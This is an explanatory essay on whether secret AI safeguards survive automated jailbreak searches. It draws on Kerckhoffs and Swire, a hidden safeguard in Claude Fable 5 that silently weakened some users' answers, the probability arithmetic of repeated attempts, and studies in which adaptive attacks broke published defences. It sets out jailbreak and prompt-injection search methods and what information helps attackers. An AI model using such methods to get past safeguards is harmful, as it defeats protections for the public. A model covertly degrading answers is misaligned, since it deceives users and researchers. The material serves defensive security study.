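# Whether hidden AI safeguards withstand automated search for jailbreaks

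## What is kept secret, and what it would mean for the secret to last

AI safeguards are measures that keep an AI model from giving harmful help, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They include training that teaches the model to decline some requests, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model answers, monitoring of past conversations, and rules about who may hold an account. Developers make only some of this public. A safeguard is hidden when its developer keeps its existence, workings or decisions from the user.

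Hiding safeguards is a natural precaution because people try to get round them. Some do so systematically, by hand or with a program, sending many inputs and using the results to choose the next ones. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, which anyone with an account has. People have long disagreed about whether a defence should depend on attackers not knowing how it works, first over military ciphers, then over software, and now over AI.

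### The path of a request

A chatbot's safety filter reads a user's question before the model answers. The filter is usually a smaller AI model, called a classifier, that sorts text into what the system should block and what it should allow. Its decision on one exchange is called its verdict. The user notices nothing if the filter allows the question, but if the filter blocks it, the developer decides what the user sees. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters for cybersecurity questions. When they block a question, the user gets a notice and the question goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

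A question that passes the filter reaches the main model. Safety training has changed the model itself rather than adding a separate checkpoint, so the model may decline in its own words, help in part or answer in full. Unless the developer marks the difference, a user may be unable to tell a refusal by the model from a block by the filter. An output filter then checks the answer and can withhold it. Later, the developer analyses its logs for patterns of misuse that would not be visible in any single conversation. The user doesn't see this review, but the developer may close their account as a result. Each layer has weaknesses, but an attacker has to get through several of them, an arrangement Anthropic calls "defense in depth".

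*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic builds one family of filters. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with (such as college chemistry homework) and what it may not (such as making certain restricted chemicals). It then generates artificial examples from those rules and trains the filter on them. In the current version, a lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. That classifier reads the question and answer together, because Anthropic's testers had found answers that looked harmless unless read with the question. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing required and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic.

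The developer also has to choose a threshold, the degree of suspicion at which the filter blocks a request. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately chose a strict threshold for Fable 5, so the filter blocks many cybersecurity questions that are probably benign. The company calls these extra blocks a safety margin, which is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter only gets answers to harmless requests.

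### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a publisher's chatbot might be forbidden to give away the ending of a new detective novel. It refuses when a reader asks for the murderer's name. But when another reader asks for the butler's diary entry on the day after the arrest, the chatbot includes the name, because the request looks like creative writing and not like the questions the publisher expected.

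Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on someone's behalf. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to compare hotels from their websites, and the assistant ranks one hotel first because the hotelier added a line to his page telling AI assistants to do so. The user is the victim, and the attacker may never see the answer, so he has less to learn from unless he runs the same assistant himself.

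If the diary request works only for that one novel, it is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In this example, it would reveal the ending of every book in the publisher's catalogue. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, explains in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team looks for universal jailbreaks because a seriously harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, and one lucky success would not be enough to complete it.

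Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently, which matters when comparing their results. Anthropic uses the term only for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), applies it to any attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

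### Four things a developer can hide

Secrecy is most complete when a developer hides the fact that a safeguard exists at all. For instance, a developer might review logs for a certain kind of misuse without announcing it. Public examples are hard to find because a safeguard that people can cite is no longer secret in this sense.

More commonly, a developer discloses that a safeguard exists but hides details of how it works, such as the filter's training examples, the text of the policy behind them, or the threshold. How much is hidden varies. In July 2026, Anthropic published a long list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filters should block and allow, from ransomware to routine debugging. Such a list reveals the policy but not the trained filter, so a reader still cannot work out from it how the filter will treat a borderline question.

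When a filter fires, a developer can tell the user, or can hide this by letting the conversation continue while the system records the exchange for later review. A developer can also use silent degradation, which means giving a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, who may attribute the poor result to the model's limits.

These secrets are largely independent. A website can openly reject a comment without explaining its rules, which shows the verdict but hides the workings. The reverse also happens. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the technical document issued with the model, described a safeguard that would limit help with building frontier AI models and would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. The exception is that a notice that a filter has fired also reveals that the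 filter exists, so a developer who wants to hide a safeguard's existence has to hide its verdicts as well.

### Design secrecy and key secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, made the classic statement on such secrets in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883. One of his six requirements for a military cipher is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret value that the users choose and can replace.

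Kerckhoffs's principle only requires designers to assume that their method is public while they create it, as Petitcolas, a security researcher who put the 1883 article online, points out. They don't have to publish everything, though people often read the principle that way. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) even grant that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to work out what it is, but they object to relying on this as the main protection.

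A secret key differs from a secret design partly in how many possibilities an attacker must search. A key of 128 random bits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> years on average to find the right one, and in a sound cipher a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it with a new one.

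A hidden filter design offers no such guarantee. Nobody can calculate in advance how many phrasings an attacker must try before one gets through, and an attempt that nearly works may well point towards one that does. Replacing the design requires new training data and another round of testing. The threshold falls somewhere between a key and a design, because a developer can change it far more easily than the rest of the filter. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that after launch the company moved the boundary of its biology filter so that it would block many fewer benign requests. But most exchanges lie far from the boundary and get the same verdict after such a move, so an attacker who had mapped the old boundary could still use much of what he had learned. Some theoretical constructions do place a random key inside a model where no practical search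 can find it, but the filters described above rely on trained judgement about what a text means, which is part of their design.

### Measures of lasting

A safeguard can stay secret after it stops protecting the model. An attacker may find a working jailbreak without learning anything about the filter's training data. A filter may also keep working after its design becomes public. Safety depends on the protection, and Anthropic itself considers it probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. It is therefore more useful to measure the resources an attacker needs to break a safeguard and what the attacker gains by doing so.

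One can count the attempts to break a safeguard. Anthropic reports 198,000 attempts on its newer filters over more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is a good result, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and a raw count does not distinguish clumsy attempts from expert ones.

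FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, and calculated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58. The search found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one this way would likely cost more than $14,000. That estimate assumes a low-effort attacker with one particular set of tools, and doesn't cover other ways of breaking the models. Within a week, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

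Expert hours capture some of the skill that the other counts leave out. Davies reports that his team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours to break another released six months later. He calls the measure rough, and it varies widely within a single model. In one case, the team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. The team has still broken every model it has tried.

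All these figures measure what it takes to find a jailbreak, but the next person to use it may need almost no effort or money. Two draft rating schemes therefore score how easy a technique is to obtain. Anthropic's scheme, proposed in July 2026, gives a discoverability score of zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work and the maximum score to one that is already public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released a similar scheme for comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

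The public notices how many calendar days a safeguard lasts. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. On 30 June Anthropic announced a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. By that measure, the original safeguard lasted at most three days.

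That looks less dramatic given how little the bypass unlocked. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, so it classed the bypass as minor. The company was judging its own product, but in general a jailbreak that yields only what other tools already offer does the defender little harm. The Forum's draft builds this into its scores. According to Tom's Hardware, a technique gets zero for scope if it is tied to one specific action or target, and three, the top score, if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack.

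Supporters of secrecy argue that an attacker who cannot see a filter's rules or verdicts has little information to guide the search, which makes attacks difficult enough to protect people. Critics reply that the attacker can use the model's answers as a guide, so anyone who keeps trying will eventually get past a hidden safeguard. Others think that secrecy makes little difference and that the outcome depends on how fast a developer detects a successful attack and fixes the vulnerability.

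## The case for keeping safeguards hidden

Even critics of secrecy, such as Hall and colleagues, grant that an attacker who knows little about a system has more work to do. The disagreement is over how much that extra work protects the system, and for how long. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to settle the question for computer security in general. He started from two slogans that cannot both be true everywhere, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he set out the conditions under which each is right. He accepted Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers, as he explained in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), and asked how far it could be extended to other defences.

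### When secrecy helps the defender

According to Swire, disclosing how a defence works may help attackers by showing them a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to repair it. Secrecy makes sense when disclosure would help attackers a lot and defenders only a little. Swire calls this the military paradigm. An army can tell its officers which part of a minefield needs repair without telling anyone else, because it knows who they are and can give them orders. Openness makes sense in the opposite case, which he calls the open source paradigm, after software whose code anyone can read. If thousands of businesses run the same program, its maker can hardly warn them all about a flaw without attackers hearing of it too, and outside programmers may help to fix it.

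Most commercial chatbots run on the developer's own computers, so a change to a filter reaches every user at once, and no customer has to understand or install anything. Outside experts might still spot flaws that the developer missed, but the developer can invite some of them to test the system in confidence.

Swire then asks why secrecy works for armies but so often fails for computers. He answers that a secret protects best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in, but one who has seen it will walk around it. How soon the pit stops working depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, how well they share what they learn, and whether the defender moves the pit.

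Attacks on a fortress are rare because attackers risk their lives, but a hacker can probe a network thousands of times, from anywhere, for almost nothing. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy of the program has a one in twelve chance of choosing the safe way, while one with a dozen copies is certain to find it, using six or seven copies on average.

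Dave Aitel, who ran a computer security company, thought that even this example made secrecy look too effective. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) pointed out that he controls the machine on which he studies a program, so he needs only one copy and can always return it to an earlier state. He mentioned web applications as a rare exception, because they run on someone else's computers. Commercial chatbots do too. An attacker cannot copy or rewind the filter, and every attempt passes through the servers of the developer, who can record it and close the account. This is perhaps the best reason to think that secrecy works better for AI safeguards than for ordinary software. It does not apply to models that anyone can download, and it is weaker if attackers can easily open new accounts.

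What attackers learn from an attempt depends on how the defence works. An attacker can find a pit hidden under leaves by poking at them with a stick, but a burglar may pass a hidden camera many times without knowing that it is there. Swire therefore thinks that secrecy about surveillance stays useful even against repeated attacks. In an AI system, a notice that a filter has blocked a request reveals the filter to the attacker, while a later review of the logs, like the camera's recording, happens without the attacker seeing it.

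Even so, a defender who acts on what a hidden safeguard detects reveals something about it. During the First World War, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British intelligence made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using the same codes. A developer that closes an account has a similar problem, because the owner will wonder which conversation led to the closure.

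Swire called this variable L, for learning. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, warned in the Shostack + Friends post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that L is hard to estimate, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions, such as counting on weeks of safety they don't have. Swire agreed in a comment under the post.

Attackers can also learn from each other. Swire compares them to video game players, who post complete guides to a new game almost as soon as it comes out. Jailbreaks are just as easy to share, since they are often only text. Some evidence suggests that limiting disclosure slows the spread of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure. Full disclosure also raised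 the risk of a first attack. However, attackers can exploit a published flaw directly, so the study is weaker evidence for hiding the design of a filter that has no known flaw.

Knowledge can also spread slowly. Network security experts told Swire that many attackers followed a script written by someone else and did not know what to do when a step failed. A person who copies a jailbreak from a forum has much the same problem once the developer changes the filter. Secrecy may therefore keep out many unskilled people even if it does not stop an expert.

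A defender can also keep changing the safeguards. If they change at random every night, an attacker can't use what they learned the day before and has to start again. Secret keys offer similar protection, because an attacker who discovers one user's key still knows nothing about the next user's. But someone has to build the new safeguards, which must be at least as good as the old ones. The developer of a hosted chatbot can update its safeguards without changing anything on customers' computers, but after a small change to a filter's threshold, most of what an attacker has learned still applies.

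Swire combines these variables into "uniqueness", which is how closely an attack resembles a first attack. He thinks secrecy can work when uniqueness is high but is useless when uniqueness is low, and he puts many attacks on computers in the low group. Public chatbots seem to belong there too, because attackers can easily retry and share jailbreaks. A developer who wants to benefit from secrecy therefore has to change the defence often or make each attempt reveal less. Aitel objected that nobody could test Swire's theory and that Swire had not defined "effective". The theory does rank its variables only as high or low, so a developer can use it to judge which changes would make a secret last longer, but not to predict how long a hidden filter will last.

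### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to make each jailbreak attempt reveal less by hiding when a safeguard acted. The 319-page system card it published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June described a safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training the most advanced models. Anthropic worried about speeding up competitors who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such a rule is least effective against people who are willing to break it.

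Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that users would not be able to see the safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer their requests, but less effectively, and would not hand them to another model. Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of its methods. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

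In the same passage, Anthropic contrasted the new hidden safeguard with Fable 5's visible measures for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company promised to tell users whenever one of these visible measures passed a request to the older model Claude Opus 4.8.

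When Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard, its developer team explained the original choice, and Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The team said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so the company could release the model quickly while flagging very few innocent users.

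If the publisher's chatbot announces that it has blocked a question about the ending of the detective novel, a determined reader will reword the question until the announcement stops. The publisher then has to block the rewordings too, including requests for the butler's diary, and soon the filter turns away readers who only want to know what a butler does. If the chatbot instead gives a vague reply about a surprising ending, the reader may decide that it doesn't know the answer and give up. The publisher then only has to catch the obvious questions, and the filter affects few other readers. This works only if the reader doesn't realise that the chatbot is withholding the answer.

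The launch figures are consistent with this reasoning but do not prove it. According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, compared with 0.03% of traffic for the hidden safeguard. But a session can contain many requests, and people probably ask about biology and software security far more often than about training frontier models, so the visible filters would fire more often in any case.

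Anthropic's comments on the replacement are more informative. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives (harmless requests that a filter flags) while the company refined the visible version. In the revised system card, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that, to launch sooner, it had prioritized robustness and coverage for all of Fable 5's new filters and still had to improve their precision. This suggests that a developer in a hurry can make a safeguard visible by also making it broad, so that it flags more innocent users' requests.

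By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and reissued the card. Under the new policy, a request that triggers the safeguard goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal by default, with a category that indicates the reason. The company decided that users' right to know which safeguards apply to them, and why, mattered more than its argument about probing, which it did not withdraw.

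The episode does not show how long a hidden safeguard can last. Anthropic withdrew this one because of protests, not because anyone had found a way past it, and two days would have been a short test anyway. The safeguard was also only partly secret. Anthropic had disclosed that it existed and what it covered, and hid only whether it had acted on a particular request. The suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June was a separate event that concerned the visible cybersecurity safeguards.

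Swire's theory gives some reason to doubt that the secret would have lasted. He advised defenders to assume that secrecy gives no protection against a determined and competent adversary, and a company that builds frontier models is likely to be one. Its engineers, who evaluate models for a living, could give the same task to Fable 5 and a rival model and compare the results. With enough trials they would notice a weakness, sooner if it was large. Hiding the safeguard would still slow a competitor down by forcing it to check every answer, but honest users would have to do the same checking.

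### What hiding costs honest users

Some of the protest had little to do with secrecy, and making the safeguard visible does not address it. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

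Other critics objected to the hiding itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". This problem extends far beyond 0.03% of traffic. An engineer whose training code runs badly may suspect the safeguard even when the model has made an ordinary mistake, and can't easily tell which it was. Announcing the safeguard in the system card gave people a reason to be suspicious. If Anthropic had said nothing, users would have trusted the answers for longer, but would have had much more reason to be angry if they found out.

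Supporters of hidden safeguards can reply that safety training already shapes a model's answers without notice, and that users cannot see what a differently trained model would have written. The comparison holds only partly, because training gives everyone the same model and outsiders can test how it behaves. The hidden safeguard gave a weaker version of the model to particular users because of what they appeared to be doing.

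This difference matters to independent researchers. Suppose a university group tests how well Fable 5 builds systems for training AI, to judge how soon AI might speed up its own development. If the hidden safeguard acts during the test, the group will record a low score and may conclude that the model is less capable, and therefore less worrying, than it is. A visible fallback also lowers the score, but the group can count the affected answers and report them. In the revised card, for example, Anthropic explains that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its filters send those tasks to Opus 4.8. A developer can also give selected evaluators a version without the safeguard, and Anthropic lets outside testers use different versions of its models, but researchers with ordinary accounts don't have that option.

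Mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody can see them. On release day, users posted examples of Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters in action, and Lambert thought the filters looked quite sensitive. Nobody could post such examples of the hidden safeguard, so the public had only Anthropic's word that it produced very few false positives. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample of the flagged conversations, but a reviewer may be unable to tell from the text alone whether a question about training infrastructure comes from a rival company or from a student with an ambitious project. The student could have cleared this up, but would not have known there was anything to report.

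Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a way to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert thought the safeguard looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position than a safety measure. In his 2001 draft, Swire had predicted that companies with monopoly power would hide more about their systems than is good for society. Anthropic has strong competitors, but it alone decided what to hide, and the safeguard was aimed at people who might compete with it. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger, but because the safeguard was hidden, outsiders could do little to check whether it acted only where the company said it would.

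Lambert praised the quick change, but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Most of these objections concern silent degradation. They are much weaker against a developer that refuses openly and keeps only its filter's threshold or training examples secret, because the user at least knows that an answer was withheld.

### Concealing which layer blocked a request

Some researchers who test layered defences advise developers to hide only whether the input filter, the model itself or the output filter stopped a request. The system still refuses openly, but every refusal should look the same and take the same time.

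Layers protect a system best when an attacker has to get past all of them at once. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 30 tries. The possible phrasings of a request can't be counted this way, but an attacker who knows which layer blocked a request gains a similar advantage. Even if the wording of a refusal doesn't identify the layer, a quick refusal might point to the first filter, because that filter can refuse before the model has written anything.

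In Swire's terms, the advice reduces what attackers learn from each attempt without deceiving anyone. An honest user still knows that the system refused and can complain, and the developer can check its logs to see which layer was responsible. The researchers' evidence comes from a system they assembled, probably from much smaller models than commercial developers use, and some attacks succeeded even without knowing which layer had blocked earlier attempts. This evidence supports uniform refusals as an easy precaution on top of layers that are already strong.

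Anthropic's visible safeguards follow the advice only in part. A notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over a request shows that a filter, rather than the main model's own training, reacted. Programmers also receive a category that reveals which subject the filter detected. A biologist can use this information to work out why Fable 5 did not answer an ordinary laboratory question, and an attacker can use it to decide what to change. A developer could keep most of the benefit to the biologist by naming the subject in every refusal, whichever layer refused, although an attacker would still learn which subject to disguise.

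## The case that a hidden design yields to repeated trying

Uniform refusals reduce what an attacker learns from each attempt, but he may not need to learn much if he can make enough attempts. Suppose a reader wants the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer. He can ask in a thousand different ways, or write a program that does it for him. He loses almost nothing when a question fails, and he can reuse and share any phrasing that works. He doesn't need to know the filter's rules, or even that there is a filter, because he can see whether the answer contains a name.

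Critics of secrecy conclude that a hidden design only delays a patient attacker. The length of the delay depends on how often attempts succeed, which varies enormously among safeguards. Some that did very well in their designers' own tests failed after a few dozen automated attempts, while others have stopped nearly all of several hundred thousand.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

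If each attempt to get past a system has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. A developer who tests the same system with only 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If the developer then reduces the chance of success per attempt to a tenth of what it was, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This would seriously hinder someone typing by hand, but a program could make the extra attempts with little difficulty.

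In practice, p varies between requests. A filter may reliably catch a question that resembles its training examples and often miss one that resembles ordinary chemistry homework. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For each request, the chance of success grew with repeated attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests grew much more slowly, because attempts soon succeeded on the easy requests and only the hard ones remained.

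Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success for a third of the requests, 0.1% for another third and 0.001% for the rest. The attacker would succeed on about 22% of the requests after 10 attempts at each, 55% after 1,000 and 88% after 100,000. If every request had the average chance of about 3.4%, 1,000 attempts at each would be enough for practically all of them.

When many requests have a p close to zero, the average can follow a power law. The share of requests that have still not succeeded after N attempts is then roughly aN<sup>−b</sup>, where a and b depend on the model and the requests. If b were 0.5, an attacker would need four times as many attempts to halve that share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this pattern appears only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, had no such group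 of very hard requests. Every request succeeded within the available attempts, and average success rose faster than a power law allows.

The power law is some comfort to defenders, since getting a harmful answer to the best-protected requests may take a very long time. But it also means that a developer can't judge the danger from a small test that produced no harmful answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary, so even a query that it almost always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the share of a query's answers that are harmful its elicitation probability, p. If users send n different queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the elicitation probability of query i. Much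 of that chance often comes from the few queries with the largest p.

Jones and colleagues therefore measured these probabilities on a small set of queries and used the ten highest to extrapolate the maximum in a much larger set. They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. An attacker who tries many phrasings gains more than the simple formula suggests, because he can find the phrasing most likely to work and repeat it.

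Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, so a real attacker might do better than the forecast, but a good filter can make him do worse. A filter usually treats identical text the same way, so repeating a blocked message word for word rarely helps. If the filter detects a whole style of attack, p for that style may be practically zero, however many variants the attacker tries. The developer may also close his account. If p is 0.1%, an attacker who loses each account after 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success per account. Finally, someone who needs many answers for a harmful project has to obtain all of them and recognise which are correct, and a novice may be unable to do that.

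### Four ways of finding a jailbreak

Attackers usually build on earlier attempts rather than trying inputs at random. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe successful attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, keeps the most promising inputs and revises them. Methods differ in who or what proposes the inputs and in how much of the system the attacker has to see.

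People can search for jailbreaks with only an ordinary account. They can invent an approach that nobody has tried, and they can tell from a refusal what to change. They are slow, but a public competition makes up for this with numbers. Nasr and colleagues ran one in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by writing prompt injections against AI agents, and the participants beat every challenge. The researchers compared them with an automated search on 29 of the test scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, in some cases after as few as 50 queries, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people tried and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, only one did better than the search, with 75%.

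Recombining known techniques requires an account and a collection of published jailbreaks, but no skill in inventing new ones. The nonprofit FAR.AI ranked leading models using a toolkit of 67 building blocks, most of them taken from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain that they adapted most techniques instead of copying them because developers block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The underlying idea often still works when reworded. Recombination quickly finds many jailbreaks for weakly protected models but tends to stall against strongly protected ones.

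An attacker can also have one AI model write attempts against another and revise them based on the results. The attacker needs access to the target's outputs, a willing model, and some way to score partial success, though some automated searches need only the filter's decision to block or allow. Nasr and colleagues used two versions of this method. In the first, a model improved on earlier attempts included in its instructions. In the second, they also trained the attacking model on its successes. Where the first version worked, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the target model. The attempts varied widely, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

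Numerical optimisation calculates which small change to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. It normally requires the model's internal numbers, which users of a hosted chatbot can't see, but an attacker can run the calculation on a downloaded model and hope that the result also works on the chatbot. The method is also harder to apply to text than to images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can. One standard version uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to produce a short string of text. Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence, where they succeeded on 96% of harmful requests.

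Developers can use the same methods before attackers do. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports running automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. Few attackers can match that computing power, but they need to find only one weakness that the developer missed.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

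Researchers had seen confident claims about defences proved wrong before chatbots existed. An image classifier may mislabel a picture after changes too small for anyone to notice. Many papers proposed defences against this that looked strong in the papers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues recount that other researchers then regularly broke these defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. The papers they cite for this include Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020).

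*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018) describes a mistake that is relevant to secrecy. Some defences made it hard to calculate which change would fool the classifier, but the classifier was still easy to fool. Attackers who understood this found another way to do the calculation.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, think that language model researchers often repeat the error of testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a generic program that nobody has adjusted to it. The team took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and attacked each with a suitable method that adapted to the defence. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases for most of the defences.

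Defences that gave the model more careful instructions did little against adaptive attacks. Two of them let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Training on known attacks did not help much either. One model trained this way resisted 98% of the fixed attacks but only 4% of the adaptive ones. The team also tested four filters with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The search got past three of them in at least 90% of cases and past the fourth in 71%.

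Attacks on MELON, one of the 12 defences, directly test how much secrecy helps. MELON protects an assistant that reads outside material, such as the hotel websites in the earlier example. It runs the model a second time with the traveller's request replaced by a different, hidden one. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably comes from instructions planted in the material, and MELON raises an alarm. The automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence, even though an attacker who doesn't know about the hidden request should find it hard to prepare for it. With full knowledge of how MELON works, the search succeeded in 95% of cases.

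Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, since the hidden design stopped 24% of the attacks and the known design only 5%. But a defence that fails about three times out of four is of little use. Participants in the human competition also got through, although they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had any defence. Most of their submissions failed, and against MELON no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. Even at a success rate of 0.4%, however, 1,000 submissions have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

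These results do not transfer directly to the filters around a commercial chatbot. Three of the four filters were small, openly available programs. The researchers also gave their search each filter's confidence score, which would tell an attacker whether he was getting closer. A commercial developer would normally hide that score. The researchers were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The results also depended on the main model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Most of this resistance came from the model itself, because the search succeeded in only 75% of cases when there was no added defence.

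The team also left out a group of defences in which an assistant plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. Planted instructions can't change the plan afterwards, so the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. Such an assistant is less useful because it can't respond to what it reads, but its protection doesn't depend on hiding the design. These defences are the best exception to the view that every defence fails after enough attempts.

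### Filters that withstood long testing

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules, have a much better record. Anthropic first invited outsiders to break a prototype, and estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic then built an improved version and reports that 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against it in automated tests, compared with 86% against an unguarded model.

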